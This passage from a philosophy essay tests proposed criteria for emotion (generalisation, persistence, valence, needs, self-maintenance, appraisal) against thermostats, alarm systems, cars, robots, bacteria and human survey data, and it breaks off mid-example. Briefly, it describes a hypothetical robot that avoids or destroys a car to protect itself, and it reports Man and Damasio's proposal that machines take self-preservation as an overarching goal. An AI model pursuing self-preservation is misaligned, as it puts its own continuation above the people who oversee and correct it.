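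According to Adolphs, the amygdala, the hypothalamus and some neighbouring structures in vertebrates combine information from several senses into an abstract signal, such as the presence of a predator or a rival. The periaqueductal grey then coordinates breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and movement. The signal is simpler than the inputs and outputs it connects, since predators differ in many ways and an escape uses many muscles and glands. Adolphs likens it to a JPEG file, which stores a photograph compactly by leaving out redundant information.

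His clearest illustration is an octopus changing colour. Its brain reduces a detailed view of the surroundings to a few statistics and uses them to control millions of pigment cells in the skin. But the octopus need not be afraid when it does this, and Adolphs mentions a suggestion that the architecture is a general feature of nervous systems. Thirst also has this architecture. Heat, salty food and blood loss all cause it, and it makes an animal search for water, drink, and accept water it would otherwise refuse. Adolphs doesn't count thirst as an emotion, so fan-in and fan-out can't be sufficient for emotion, even among animals.

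### An exact form

The condition can be made more precise. Let S be the stimulus, X the internal state, C the context and R the response. The state generalises if several kinds of S change X, if X changes several kinds of R, and if

P(R | X, C, S) ≈ P(R | X, C)

The left side is the probability of a response given the state, the context and the stimulus. The right side leaves out the stimulus. If the two are nearly equal, someone who knows the state and the context learns little more about the response from knowing what caused the state. Statisticians say that X and C "screen off" S from R.

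Suppose a badly frightened mouse runs on 80% of occasions when shelter is near and on 10% when it is far. The state meets the requirement if these figures are the same whether a shadow or a loud noise frightened the mouse. The state fails if, with shelter equally near, the mouse runs from the shadow on 80% of occasions but from an equally frightening noise on only 40%. The formula sets no limit on how much the stimulus may add to the state's effect, so a researcher has to choose one.

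A thermostat with one sensor passes the screening test, since the heater gives the same heat whatever switched it on. It fails the requirement of many causes and many effects because it has one kind of input and one kind of output. The knee jerk fails for the same reason. The brain's eye-position integrator takes commands from voluntary eye movements and from the balance organs, but it controls only the position of the eyes.

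The condition should require that physically different inputs come together inside the system. An open window, a frosty night and a broken door can all switch on the thermostat's heater, but their effects combine in the room and reach the device as a single physical quantity, the temperature at the sensor. A tiger's stripes and the sound of a gunshot have no such quantity in common, so the nervous system has to combine them itself.

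### Testing for a state nobody can see

The formula assumes that someone can measure X. When X is hidden, experimenters can look for its effects in the way several responses vary together. Suppose a faint noise frightens a mouse on half of all trials. A frightened mouse freezes with a probability of 0.8, and its heart speeds up with a probability of 0.8. For a calm mouse both probabilities are 0.2. Each response then occurs on half of the trials, and both occur together on

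0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.34

or 34% of them. If two unconnected mechanisms produced the responses, each working on half of the trials, both would occur together on only 25%. The noise is the same every time, so something else must link freezing to heart rate.

The philosopher Elliott Sober worked out tests of this kind. *Black box inference* (1998) proposes a procedure for deciding when to assume a variable between observed causes and effects, and applies it to an experiment on response generalisation and to the question of whether chimpanzees understand minds. *Snipping or Editing?* (Andrews, 2016) discusses a later proposal by Sober, based on experiments in which chimpanzees could steal food. They mostly reached through an opaque tunnel rather than a clear one, and preferred a quiet trapdoor to a noisy one. Sober suggested giving the same animals both tasks close together in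 time. Success in one task should predict success in the other if the chimpanzees think about what a competitor notices, but not if they have learned separate rules about tunnels and noises.

Andrews objects that a chimpanzee could connect the tasks without any idea of minds. It might group transparent tunnels and noisy trapdoors as things that lead to detection. Detection doesn't require a mind, since litmus paper can detect acid. The correlation would show that there was a common variable, but not what kind. Similarly, the mouse's freezing and heart rate might vary together because it was drowsy on half of the trials and barely heard the noise.

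A common variable also makes the model simpler, with 16 connections instead of 60. But Clatterbuck's *Using Causal Models to Think About Mindreading* points out that methods that weigh a model's fit against its complexity explain the advantage of such variables without providing a way to test for them. Changing the variable directly provides better evidence. When researchers silenced the pCd neurons in male flies, both courtship and fighting changed, so those neurons contribute to something the two behaviours share, though this doesn't establish that it is an emotion.

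### Semiflexibility

Adolphs and Andler think generalisation should have limits. Their term "semiflexibility" means that emotions have a wider range of inputs, outputs and durations than reflexes, but a narrower range than deliberate action. They compare an emotion to the "scripts" of early artificial intelligence, which specified what typically happens in a setting such as a restaurant. Diners can order different dishes and pay in different ways, but the script limits the variety.

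Context has a limited influence too. Adolphs and Andler argue that anything may be relevant to a belief, whereas only certain kinds of information can contribute to a given emotion. They see some advantage in this restriction, because an antelope that sees a lion has to stop grazing at once, and considering every possible response would take too long. Fear only motivates the antelope to get away, while other processes work out whether it turns left or right around a bush.

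Semiflexibility therefore has an upper limit as well as a lower one. The brain's reward system, which Adolphs considers too general to be an emotion, lies above the upper limit. Neither limit is quantified. Adolphs and Andler say that what sets the permissible ranges is a large open question, and that the ranges differ between emotions and between individuals, and change with learning. So semiflexibility describes a region between two familiar extremes, but is little help in judging an unfamiliar device that falls somewhere in the middle.

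### An alarm level in a building

Fire alarms are an obvious candidate for such a device. *Fire Alarm Basics*, a fact sheet from the US National Fire Protection Association, describes heat, smoke and carbon monoxide detectors that send signals to one control unit. In the City of Little Rock's *Fire Alarm Sequence of Events Generic Checklist*, pulling a manual alarm or setting off a sprinkler sounds the general alarm, shuts smoke doors and dampers, stops the air-handling units, sends a signal to the control panel, unlatches locked exits, returns the lifts and pressurises the stairwells with fans.

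A fire alarm system has fan-in and fan-out, but it doesn't require a central state. The Little Rock checklist has a separate list for smoke detectors. Some of their functions may need two detectors to go off, and in residential buildings a single detector would not sound the general alarm. Predicting what the building will do therefore requires knowing which device started the alarm, as well as that the alarm is on. Engineers often specify such systems as a grid, with a row for each input, a column for each output and a mark wherever an input triggers an output. The grid is a set of direct connections, much like the behaviourists' picture of an animal, and the exact form of generalisation rightly excludes it.

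But an engineer could easily give the building a central state. Let L be an alarm level, and let h, s and q be readings for heat, smoke and poor air quality, scaled so that they can be added together. With time in minutes,

dL/dt = −L/5 + h + s + q

This is a leaky integrator with three inputs and a time constant of 5 minutes. Suppose the emergency lights come on when L reaches 1, the stairwell fans start at 2 and the exit doors unlatch at 3. The table compares smoke alone with a fire that affects all three readings. In both cases the input continues until L levels off and then stops.

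| | Smoke alone | Heat, smoke and poor air |
|---|---|---|
| Total input per minute | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Level at which L settles | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Lights come on after | 2.6 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Fans start after | 8.0 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| Doors unlatch after | Never | 4.6 minutes |
| L falls below 1 after the input stops | 4.6 minutes later | 8.0 minutes later |

The alarm level persists and is graded. It has several physically different causes and several kinds of effect, and once L is known, it makes no difference which detector raised it. The building therefore passes the screening test perfectly, although no one has shown that a mouse does.

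L also affects the response to new stimuli. Eight minutes after the smoke has cleared, L is still 0.5, so a brief burst of heat that adds 0.6 takes it past 1 and turns on the lights. The same burst would have done nothing in a building that had been quiet all day. The shaken bees' response to ambiguous odours is more interesting, but in both cases an earlier disturbance changes the response to a different stimulus.

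### A car in reduced-power mode

The second example is limp mode, which cars already use. It is a fail-safe mode that a car's engine computer may enter when it finds a fault in the electronic throttle. According to the manual for one Toyota engine, the computer cuts the current to the throttle motor, and a spring returns the valve to an angle of 6 degrees. The computer then controls engine power by adjusting the fuel injection and ignition timing based on how far the driver presses the pedal, so the car can still move slowly.

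The manual's fail-safe chart lists 18 fault codes for the throttle system alone, any one of which is enough to start this mode. Once the car is in the mode, its response depends on the pedal position but not on the original fault, so the mode and the context screen off the cause. This one state has many possible causes and acts on the throttle, the fuel and the ignition. In many cars, it continues until the driver switches off the ignition, even if the fault has cleared.

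The 18 fault codes all come from one system, so they may be closer to 18 ways of tapping the same tendon than to 18 kinds of stimulus. That objection is fair, but it applies to animals too, since someone has to decide whether a tiger and a bear are two kinds of stimulus or one. The car is weaker on grading, because reduced power as described here is either on or off, like the thermostat's heater. Some designs have a more severe mode that holds the engine at idle, and a car with both modes would have three levels.

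### Learning, context and unfamiliar threats

The building controller has fixed inputs, but an animal can learn new ones. If a tone reliably comes before an electric shock, a mouse comes to fear the tone. Anderson and Adolphs note that the learned response can differ from the original one, since the mouse may jump at the shock but freeze at the tone. This suggests that the tone has become connected to a central state rather than to a particular movement.

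Requiring learned inputs would exclude the building as described, but a small addition would let it meet the requirement. Suppose the controller also has a sensor on the kitchen door, with a weight w that starts at zero. Whenever the door opens shortly before an alarm, the controller moves w a fifth of the remaining distance to 1. After five such occasions w is 0.67, and opening the door now raises the alarm level on its own. Like the mouse's tone, the door comes to affect every response at once. Some reflexes learn as well: a person who repeatedly hears a tone before a puff of air to the eye will begin to blink at the tone. Requiring learning would therefore exclude fixed devices but not adaptive ones, which are common.

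The defender might require that the choice of response depend on context, as when a mouse runs if shelter is near and freezes if it isn't. The building could meet this requirement too, by unlatching its doors only when people are inside. Adding more such conditions makes the behaviour gradually more flexible, but no particular number of them turns a controller into a different kind of thing.

Context also creates a problem for the exact form, because it isn't always clear what counts as context and what as stimulus. Adolphs reports that one column of the periaqueductal grey is associated with defence against predators and another with defence against members of the same species. A mouse may therefore defend itself differently against a cat and a rival mouse in the same surroundings, even when it is equally afraid of both. If so, the stimulus still matters once the state and the surroundings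 are known, and fear in mice fails the test.

A strict reading of the requirement risks excluding the mouse. One could avoid this by saying that the mouse has two states, fear of predators and fear of rivals. But each state then has fewer causes, and if researchers keep dividing states whenever the stimulus matters, they may end up with one state per stimulus, which is a collection of reflexes. One could instead count the kind of threat as context, but then any influence of the stimulus can be relabelled as context, and no system can fail the requirement, not even the fire alarm with no central state.

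In the imaginary building, everything passes through L because someone designed it that way, but there is reason to doubt that animals have such a tidy bottleneck. Kryklywy, Ehlers and colleagues (2020), in *From Architecture to Evolution*, dispute the common view that the senses deliver emotionally neutral signals for central brain structures to evaluate. They argue that theories of human emotion have neglected evidence from senses other than vision, and that emotion is less centralised than those theories assume. Adolphs keeps the central state but acknowledges that the brain is full of feedback and of connections that skip levels.

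The last repair is to require abstraction over unfamiliar stimuli. The building's level is a sum of readings from sensors that an engineer chose, so a new danger has no effect unless it produces heat, smoke or bad air. Adolphs thinks emotions evolved when brains became able to pick out what related challenges have in common. A person can be frightened by a kind of weapon invented after they were born. Abstraction is harder to build than a learned weight and is probably the most demanding of the three repairs.

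Even so, it looks like a matter of degree. Adolphs compares the brain's compression to that of variational autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to summarise complicated data in a few numbers. Once trained, such a network can also summarise new examples, with varying success. Adolphs distinguishes the two because emotion circuits cause behaviour, whereas these statistical models only relate two sets of data. But a network connected to doors and fans would cause things too. Animals' responses to new situations are also limited. Paul and Mendl mention island species that show no fear of new threats after many generations almost without predators, but it would be strange to conclude that these animals have no emotions.

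### What persistence and grading still contribute

Persistence still excludes some systems after generalisation is added. If L = h + s + q replaces the building's equation, the level has three causes and three effects but no memory, so it disappears as soon as the smoke does. Grading likewise excludes a car with a single reduced-power mode. But both exclusions are easy to reverse, by adding a leak and a store to the building or a second mode to the car.

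Persistence and graded intensity are more useful for testing whether there is a single state. While a stimulus is present, it's hard to tell whether a response follows from the state or directly from the stimulus. If the state persists, an experimenter can remove the stimulus, wait and then present something new. Two animals that differ only in what frightened them should respond to the new stimulus in the same way if they are in the same state.

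Grading makes a stricter test possible. An experimenter could adjust an air puff and a noise until both make a fly run the same distance. If both act through a single graded state, they should also keep the fly away from its food for the same length of time and have equal effects on anything else the state controls. A mismatch, like the one that Paul and colleagues reported between hens' avoidance of an air puff and of a water spray, would count against a single state, unless the state has more than one dimension. It may have more than one in the flies that Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues studied. Several treatments affected both wall-following and walking, which is some evidence of fan-in, but the two measures did not always change together, so at least two internal quantities would be needed to explain them. Each extra quantity makes the condition easier to satisfy, and a state with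 as many quantities as stimuli would not compress them at all.

Passing all these tests still wouldn't establish that a state is an emotion. Adolphs describes a study in which a computer sorted the facial movements of mice into categories and found evidence of intensity, persistence and generalisation together. The states included pain and reactions to bitter and sweet tastes, which Adolphs doubts are emotions.

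## Requiring valence and needs of the system's own

The imaginary building has a central alarm level with several causes and several effects, but a fire is bad for the people inside, not for the controller. Many people would say this is why the building isn't afraid. They could therefore count a persistent, graded state as an emotion only if something is good or bad for the system that has it. This would require the state to have valence, which is already on the 2014 and 2018 lists, and the system to have needs of its own.

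### The sign of an error

The sign of a controller's error gives the direction of the error, not whether the situation is good or bad. Suppose a climate-control unit can both heat and cool, and its set point is 20 degrees. At 18 degrees the error is +2, and at 22 degrees it is −2. Both are failures to hold the set point, and the sign only determines whether the unit heats or cools. If an engineer reversed the subtraction, so that a cold room had a negative error, and adjusted the rest of the program to match, the unit would behave exactly as before.

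The size of the error, regardless of sign, comes closer to valence. It is 2 in both rooms and 0 at the set point. But it covers only the negative half of valence, because its best value, 0, means only that nothing is wrong. To cover the positive half, an engineer would have to add something like the reward in Keramati and Gutkin's model, which is the amount by which an action reduces a drive.

Sign and valence coincide when a quantity can go wrong in only one direction. A robot's battery can have too little charge but never too much, so a shortfall is always bad. Temperature and the concentration of the blood, however, can be either too high or too low.

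The integral term of the heating controller is even further from valence than the error is. Late in a long draught, it is at its highest even though the room is back at its set point and nothing is wrong. Errors of opposite sign also cancel, so an hour 2 degrees too cold followed by an hour 2 degrees too hot leaves the term where two comfortable hours would have left it. The integral term therefore persists, but it doesn't record how badly things have gone. The size of the error does measure how bad things are, but it doesn't persist.

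So valence does exclude something, provided that one and the same state has to be persistent, graded and valenced. But an engineer can easily build such a state by feeding the size of the error into a leaky integrator:

dx/dt = −x/τ + |e|

The vertical bars remove the sign of e, so x rises whether the room is too hot or too cold. With a time constant of 30 minutes, half an hour at 2 degrees from the set point raises x to 38 degree-minutes. Half an hour after the room has returned to the set point, x is still 14. The heating controller now has a lasting state that rises only when the temperature is wrong. It could use x to set how strongly it reacts to small errors, so that an hour of large errors left it more responsive for a while.

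### Whether a thermostat could be frustrated

*Painful intelligence* (Hyvärinen, 2024) uses the theory of artificial intelligence to explain human suffering. It assumes that suffering comes mainly from frustration, or failing to achieve a goal or a reward. By that definition, a thermostat in a cold room looks frustrated. The chapter *Suffering due to self-needs* points out that a simple thermostat produces an error signal when the room is too hot or too cold. At a suitable temperature it produces none, so there is certainly no suffering.

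Another chapter, *Overview of the causes and mechanisms*, gives an equation for frustration:

frustration = (expected reward − obtained reward) × certainty × attention × (number of simulations + 1)

The rewards are those the agent perceives, and certainty is how sure it is of the difference between them. Attention is how much it notices that difference. The number of simulations is how often it replays or imagines the disappointment. If the reward is better than expected, the first factor is set to zero, so only a shortfall counts and frustration, like the size of an error, is never negative. Hyvärinen uses the equation to show how the quantities are related and doesn't expect to measure anyone's suffering with it, so the numbers here are only illustrations.

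Suppose the thermostat's reward is minus the size of its error, and the expected reward is zero. In a room 2 degrees too cold, the shortfall is 2. A simple thermostat doesn't represent uncertainty about its reading, monitor anything else or simulate the room, so its frustration is 2 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 2, which is just the size of the error. Even this calculation assumes too much, because the thermostat has a set point but no expectations. Hyvärinen uses "valence" for the reward that an agent predicts from an object or a situation, so a device that makes no predictions has no valence in this sense.

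Hyvärinen then imagines a "hyperintelligent" thermostat that reads the weather forecast. It predicts that tomorrow night will be too cold for the heating system, so it suffers from fear, "at least in the computational sense", today, while the room is still warm. If it foresees a shortfall of 3 degrees, is 80% certain and runs through the coming night four times, the equation gives 3 × 0.8 × 1 × 5 = 12. The simple thermostat has no error until the cold arrives.

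The second thermostat is a much better candidate for emotion, but it differs from the first in its ability to predict, and both fail at the same task. Its fear need not persist in the strict sense either, since it lasts while the forecast is bad and might end as soon as the forecast improves. The claim that error signals produce suffering is also a hypothesis, and the equation can't be evidence for it because the equation assumes it.

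The philosopher Tom Cochrane also starts from control. In *A control theory of the mind*, a blog post about the book *The Emotional Mind*, Cochrane places simple negative-feedback mechanisms at the base of the mind and calls them "valent representations". Each one tracks a simple property and automatically triggers a response to it. Affect appears at a higher level, when the system represents whether its regulation is succeeding or failing. In a heating system, for example, an error of 2 degrees might mean that the boiler came on a minute ago, or that it has been running at full power for an hour with no effect. Regulation is failing only in the second case. Emotions are at a higher level still, because they compare the present situation with a past or future one.

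This requirement gives a principled reason to deny affect to a simple thermostat. An upgraded thermostat could show a fault message whenever an hour of full power failed to warm the room, which would at least resemble representing its own failure. But the need for warmth would still be the occupants' and not the thermostat's.

### Needs that a system does something about

A thermostat's set point comes from whoever turned the dial. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls this set point a minimal mandate and classes the thermostat as a delegated system rather than an agent. One could object that the thermostat has needs too, since it stops working without electricity, but needs of that kind are very common.

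The defender therefore has to separate trivial needs from non-trivial ones. A stone in a sense needs not to be crushed, since it would stop existing, but it does nothing to prevent this. A need is less trivial when the system must act to meet it and has internal states that make it act. A thermostat has no such need, because it does nothing to get the electricity it needs and doesn't need the room to be warm, even though it works to keep it that way.

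A battery-powered robot that seeks its charger is working to meet a need. Suppose it normally returns to the charger when its battery is down to 20%. Its shortage of charge is graded but, like hunger, ends once the need is met. An engineer could add a state that persists by raising the return threshold 10 percentage points each time the robot nearly runs out, and letting the increase fade with a time constant of one day. After one near miss the robot returns at 30%, and a day later at about 24%. After two near misses in quick succession it returns at 40%, and a day later at about 27%. This caution outlasts its cause, varies in strength and serves a need on which the robot's operation depends.

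A bacterium meets this requirement more easily. It needs food, and the chemical record in its receptors helps it swim towards food. In the simplified equations given earlier, the receptors' activity drops below its resting level when food becomes more plentiful and rises above it when food becomes scarcer. Unlike the sign of the thermostat's error, the sign of this deviation therefore indicates whether conditions are improving or deteriorating.

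It is harder to decide whether a need is the system's own. The robot may recharge only so that it can go on cleaning floors. *Suffering due to self-needs* describes a very intelligent robot sent to buy milk. Nobody programmed it to protect itself, but it works out that it can't deliver the milk if a car destroys it, so it avoids or even destroys the car. Its need to survive comes from the errand. Once it has delivered the milk, it has no further reason to avoid cars, unless it expects other tasks or rewards.

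Alternatively, a programmer could make survival a goal in itself by giving the robot a large negative reward for being destroyed and smaller ones for coming close to it. The robot would then avoid danger even when it had no errand to run. Self-preservation could also emerge if programmers used artificial evolution, since only robots that survived long enough would be copied. The behaviour might be the same in all three cases, so watching the robot dodge a car would not show whose need it was serving.

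The second robot got its goal from a programmer, but the mouse didn't choose its goals either. Hyvärinen describes evolution as the programmer of human rewards, and points out that an agent can't decide to want something else or to have had enough. If a need had to be self-chosen to be one's own, most human needs wouldn't qualify. Without that requirement, a goal that an engineer installed may be as much the robot's own as hunger is the mouse's.

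Location can also matter. An ordinary thermostat in a polar hut might fail if the hut became cold enough to disable its batteries. By keeping the hut warm, it would maintain a condition it needs, even though it is internally identical to the same model in a suburban hallway. Someone who wants to exclude this thermostat could say that it protects itself only by accident, because its designers didn't make it for that purpose.

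### What a state is for, and the duplicate with no history

That reply relies on history. Philosophers distinguish two meanings of "function". In the causal-role sense, a state's function is what it contributes to the system's abilities now. In the etiological sense, its function is the past benefit that explains why the state exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but hearts evolved because they pump, so only pumping is a function of the heart in the etiological sense.

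Adolphs and Andler use "function" in the etiological sense, which ties a state's function to its history, and they count engineering as history. They think an explanation of what a robot's emotions were for would resemble an evolutionary one.

Judged by this kind of history, the thermostat in the polar hut doesn't count as a device for protecting itself, but it still counts as a device for heating rooms. To exclude thermostats altogether, the defender would have to count only natural selection or require that the function benefit the system itself. Counting only natural selection would also exclude every engineered robot, which Adolphs and Andler don't want. If the function must benefit the system, history alone no longer settles the matter, and whose needs count remains an open question.

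The appeal to history also leads Adolphs and Andler to the odd conclusion that an exact physical duplicate of a person that has just come into existence has no emotions, even though it would flinch, weep and insist that it was frightened. They also deny that it has memories, since it could claim to recognise a face but would never have seen one before. A thermostat, however, already has the required history when it leaves the factory.

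Scarantino objects that Adolphs and Andler "cannot have it both ways". If scientists can infer a state's function from what a creature can currently do, the duplicate has the same emotions as the original person. If function depends only on history, Adolphs and Andler's alien scientists can't discover emotions by watching animals, because present behaviour needn't reveal what selection favoured in the past.

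He explains the mistake using the biologist Niko Tinbergen's four questions about behaviour, which concern its evolutionary origin, present function, mechanism and development in the individual. In his view, Adolphs and Andler confuse the first two. One can find out what a state does for an animal today without knowing how that state evolved, and its present function is usually much easier to find out.

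Adolphs and Andler reply that they need both kinds of function. The features on their list describe what emotions do now, which in ordinary animals broadly reflects what they did in the past. Scientists also never meet duplicates. This is sensible advice for researchers, but a history is a weak condition on having an emotion, because Adolphs and Andler also allow that the duplicate's position could change after interacting with the world, "however brief" the interaction. If a few seconds are enough, almost any working device will meet the condition.

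The duplicate also raises a problem for persistence. Suppose it is a copy of someone who escaped from a tiger a minute ago, with every integrator in its brain at a raised level. Its fear-like state is as intense as the original's but hasn't outlasted a stimulus, because no tiger ever threatened the duplicate. By the strict definition, the state is graded but doesn't persist. An engineer could produce the same situation in a heating controller by setting the integral term to 5 before first switching it on. Persistence, unlike intensity, therefore depends partly on the past. Anyone who thinks the duplicate is afraid in its first moment must either give up persistence as a necessary condition or define it by how the state would fade, whatever caused it.

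### A body to maintain

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) object that researchers often treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They propose that a machine's overarching goal should be self-preservation, as it is for living things, which survive by homeostasis, keeping their bodies within conditions compatible with life. According to Man and Damasio, in organisms capable of mental states, feelings express how well the body is doing and help to guide behaviour. A machine that regulated itself similarly might acquire motivation and a way to evaluate its behaviour, akin to feelings.

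Machines could regulate themselves long before this proposal. Man and Damasio present the cybernetician Ross Ashby's homeostat, a mid-twentieth-century machine that could restore its own stability after a disturbance. But if the homeostat failed to settle, its needles stayed away from the centre and the machine was otherwise unharmed.

Man and Damasio therefore turn to soft robotics, which uses flexible materials in place of rigid ones. The work they cite includes an electronic skin that can detect and locate damage, and circuits that can repair themselves. *Artificial Life, Feeling Machines, and the Text of Deconstruction*, a 2023 article on the proposal, describes such robots as deliberately "vulnerable". A robot that can be damaged and can sense where has the condition of its body to regulate as well as its battery level.

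An ordinary thermostat fails this test because the temperature it regulates is not a condition of its own body. The charger-seeking robot does better, though it is unclear how much better. In an interview with Nautilus, *Does Consciousness Require a Body*, Damasio argued that a computer is not at risk of dying as long as it has electricity. Someone could unplug it or destroy it with an axe, but it doesn't grow, age and decline as a living body does. Running out of charge also usually does a robot little harm, because it will work again when its owner recharges it, even a week later, whereas a mouse that has starved to death can't be revived with food.

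Some common machines regulate a body that they could damage. A laptop monitors its processor's temperature and runs a fan to cool it, and in some designs the processor runs the program that controls the fan. If cooling failed and nothing shut the machine down, the heat could destroy the hardware that the regulation depends on. If that program included an integral term, the laptop would have a persistent, graded state that helped keep its own body intact, but few people would call this state fear of overheating.

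A stricter version would require the system to build and repair the body it regulates. This excludes the laptop, which can cool its processor but can't make another. Longinotti (2018) similarly argues in *Agency, Qualia and Life* that agency and conscious feeling are based in the homeostatic nature of living matter, and that programming a computer can't supply them. But a bacterium is living matter too. It makes its own proteins, repairs its own membrane and dies if it fails to do so for long enough.

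| Requirement | Thermostat | Charger-seeking robot | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error or signal with a sign | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A signal that distinguishes better from worse | Yes, the size of the error | Yes, the shortage of charge | Yes, receptor activity |
| A need that it acts to meet | No, except by accident | Yes, electricity | Yes, food |
| A function that comes from its history | Yes, from engineering | Yes, from engineering | Yes, from evolution |
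| A vulnerable body that it regulates | No | Partly | Yes |
| A body that it builds and repairs | No | No | Yes |

The bacterium passes every test in the table, and it contains an integral controller whose state is persistent and graded. The strictest version of the proposal therefore excludes thermostats and present-day robots but includes one of the simplest living things. Someone who thinks that bacteria have rudimentary emotions can accept this. Anyone else needs to add a condition, such as Rolls's requirement that the system can learn new actions. Man and Damasio may be able to exclude bacteria, because they connect homeostasis with feelings only in organisms capable of mental states. But the difference between a frightened mouse and a bacterium would then be the capacity for mental states rather than self-maintenance.

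The strict version can also exclude too much if each emotion has to help maintain the body. The aroused state that Liu and colleagues found in female mice serves reproduction, and a honeybee that stings a mammal to defend its hive usually dies. Hyvärinen mentions the standard evolutionary explanation that behaviour which harms an animal can still spread its genes by helping relatives who share them. A defender of the strict version can widen "needs" to include the survival of offspring and kin, but those needs are not conditions of the individual's own body, so the link to self-maintenance becomes indirect.

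Even among states that serve the body's own needs, the requirement includes some that aren't emotions. Hunger directly serves a need, yet Adolphs doesn't count it as an emotion. The hormones that control blood sugar also serve survival, vary in amount and stay in the blood for some time after a meal, but nobody calls their level an emotion. Another group of commentators had proposed that emotions respond to what is relevant to the organism. Adolphs and Andler reply that nearly all adaptations concern survival in some way, so relevance in that broad sense can't separate emotions from other mental states. They suggest that theories of appraisal could help by specifying what an event has to mean to an animal to count as relevant.

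## Requiring the state to track significance rather than stimulus strength

The central claim of appraisal theories is that an emotional reaction depends on the individual's "subjective appraisal" of the event that came before it (Scherer, 1997). These theories try to specify what an event has to mean to a creature to cause an emotion. This suggests revising the criteria of persistence and graded intensity instead of adding further ones. Intensity would have to rise with how important the event seems to the creature, and the state would have to last until the creature judges that the situation is over. A warm stone would fail both criteria because it evaluates nothing.

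### The hose and the snake

Suppose a man walking through long grass sees a green coil by his foot, takes it for a snake and jumps back. A moment later he realises it is a garden hose. The coil looks as large as before, and larger if he bends down to inspect it, but his fear should now end. The next day he steps calmly over another coil, and a neighbour tells him afterwards that it was a snake. His fear should begin then, even though the coil is out of sight.

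The original criteria fit these cases poorly. The first fear ends before its stimulus does, so it doesn't persist in the strict sense. The second starts with a remark, and how frightened the man becomes depends little on how loudly the neighbour speaks.

Let S be the physical strength of the stimulus, X the level of the internal state, and I the importance of the event as the creature sees it. One measure of I is the probability of harm multiplied by how bad the harm would be. If the man thinks the coil is 60% likely to be a snake and rates a bite at 10, I is 6, and it drops to zero when he recognises the hose. The state meets the revised criterion of grading if X rises with I when S is constant, and does not change with S when I is constant. It meets the revised criterion of persistence if X stays above its resting level for as long as the creature takes the situation to be continuing, and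 then returns to that level.

Importance depends on the creature as well as the event. *The Evolutionary Origins of Mood and Its Disorders* (Nettle and Bateson, 2012) describes starlings that became more sensitive to another starling's alarm call when they had no water to bathe in. Their feathers were presumably in worse condition, which would make a predator harder to escape, so the same call mattered more to them.

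The revision may go too far in ruling out stimulus strength altogether. The philosophical paper *Emotional Intensity* lists an event's strength, along with its reality and relevance, among the variables that determine how intense an emotion is. When the snake turns out to be a hose, the event's reality changes. But a louder explosion is usually more dangerous, so strength and importance tend to rise together in everyday life.

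### Importance in people's own reports

People, unlike mice, can say how important an event was to them. Joep Sonnemans and Nico Frijda asked 37 students to report one emotion a week for six weeks and answer questions about it on a computer (*The determinants of subjective emotional intensity*, 1995). They tested four kinds of influence on intensity: the person's concerns (what they care about), the appraisal of the event, attempts to regulate the emotion, and the person's general tendency to respond. All four correlated with intensity, concerns most strongly.

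Sonnemans and Frijda also used the 222 episodes from the same project to ask whether emotional intensity is one quantity. For *The structure of subjective emotional intensity* (1994), the students graphed how each emotion rose and fell, and the researchers looked for groups of answers that varied together. They found six groups, which covered duration, overall felt intensity, bodily changes, later recollection, the urge to act, and changes in beliefs and long-term behaviour. Most of these correlated only moderately with overall felt intensity. An experimenter who reports that an emotion is graded should therefore say which of these quantities rose.

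Brans and Verduyn (2014), in *Intensity and Duration of Negative Emotions*, asked 408 first-year students to recall recent episodes of anger, fear, disgust, guilt, sadness and shame. The students rated each episode's intensity from 0 to 7, estimated how long it had lasted and answered questions about the event. For all six emotions, episodes tended to be more intense and last longer when the event was more important. No other appraisal of the event predicted both intensity and duration so consistently. Together, the appraisals and regulation strategies accounted for only about a third of the variation in each.

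Intensity and duration were only loosely correlated, with coefficients from 0.27 for fear to 0.41 for guilt. At the median of 0.38, each accounted for about 14% of the variation in the other. A single leaky integrator with a fixed threshold predicts a much closer relation. The students' estimates can't refute such a model, however, because they include the time the cause was present and because people remember durations poorly.

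Brans and Verduyn suggest that the correlation is lowest for fear because fear often ends when its object goes away, however intense the fear was. Stage fright, for example, fades quickly once the performance is over. This fits the revised criterion but also fits a proportional controller, whose output stops when the error does. The performance ends and the performer judges it to be over at almost the same moment, so the example can't show which one ended the fear.

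For *Which emotions last longest and why*, Verduyn and Lavrijsen (2014) gave 233 high-school pupils questionnaires covering 27 emotions, nine per pupil. Half the pupils counted an emotion as over when they first stopped feeling it, and the other half when they had fully recovered from the event. The median episode lasted 2 hours by the first definition and 5 hours by the second. Sadness lasted longest, with medians of 48 and 120 hours respectively, while the medians for fear were about 1 hour and 40 minutes respectively. If these reports are roughly right, much of what people call emotion lasts far longer than the "seconds to minutes" in Adolphs and Andler's list.

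Verduyn and Lavrijsen then tried to explain why some kinds of emotion last longer than others. Apart from intensity, the two best predictors were the importance of the events that typically caused an emotion and how much people ruminated (kept thinking about their feelings and the consequences of the event). Together these accounted for 43% of the differences in duration between kinds of emotion, but only 13% once intensity was taken into account. These figures are based on averages for each kind of emotion, such as sadness or shame, and don't predict how long a particular person's sadness will last. When the analysis included only recent episodes, the effect of rumination was no longer clearly significant.

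The survey's comparison of fear and anxiety bears directly on the revised criterion. Dutch does not clearly separate the two, so the questionnaire defined fear as a response to something present, such as a spider, and anxiety as a response to something still to come, such as a speech. Anxiety lasted significantly longer, as one would expect if the state lasts as long as the person believes the threat continues. A speech next Thursday, for example, remains a threat until Thursday. But the events that prompted fear and anxiety probably differed in other ways too.

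Rumination makes persistence harder to interpret. Suppose an insult raises someone's anger to 1, and the anger fades with a time constant of 10 minutes. If nothing renews it, it falls to 0.05 in half an hour. If the person remembers the insult every 10 minutes, and each memory adds 0.5, the anger is still at 0.79 just after the memory at one hour, and it returns to about that level with each later memory. An appraisal theorist would call this an hour of continuing evaluation, and an engineer would call it a leaky integrator that keeps receiving input. The duration of the anger doesn't favour either description.

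None of these studies measured the physical strength of the events, so they support the claim that importance matters, but not that it matters instead of stimulus strength. The direction of influence is also uncertain, since people may judge an event important partly because they felt strongly about it.

### A predator that leaves unseen

A state that lasts can be a sensible response to not knowing whether a threat has gone. Suppose a mouse sees a predator and dives into a burrow, where it can neither see nor hear what happens outside. Predators of this kind leave at a constant rate of 0.5 per minute. The probability that the predator is still there after t minutes is

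P(t) = e^(−0.5t)

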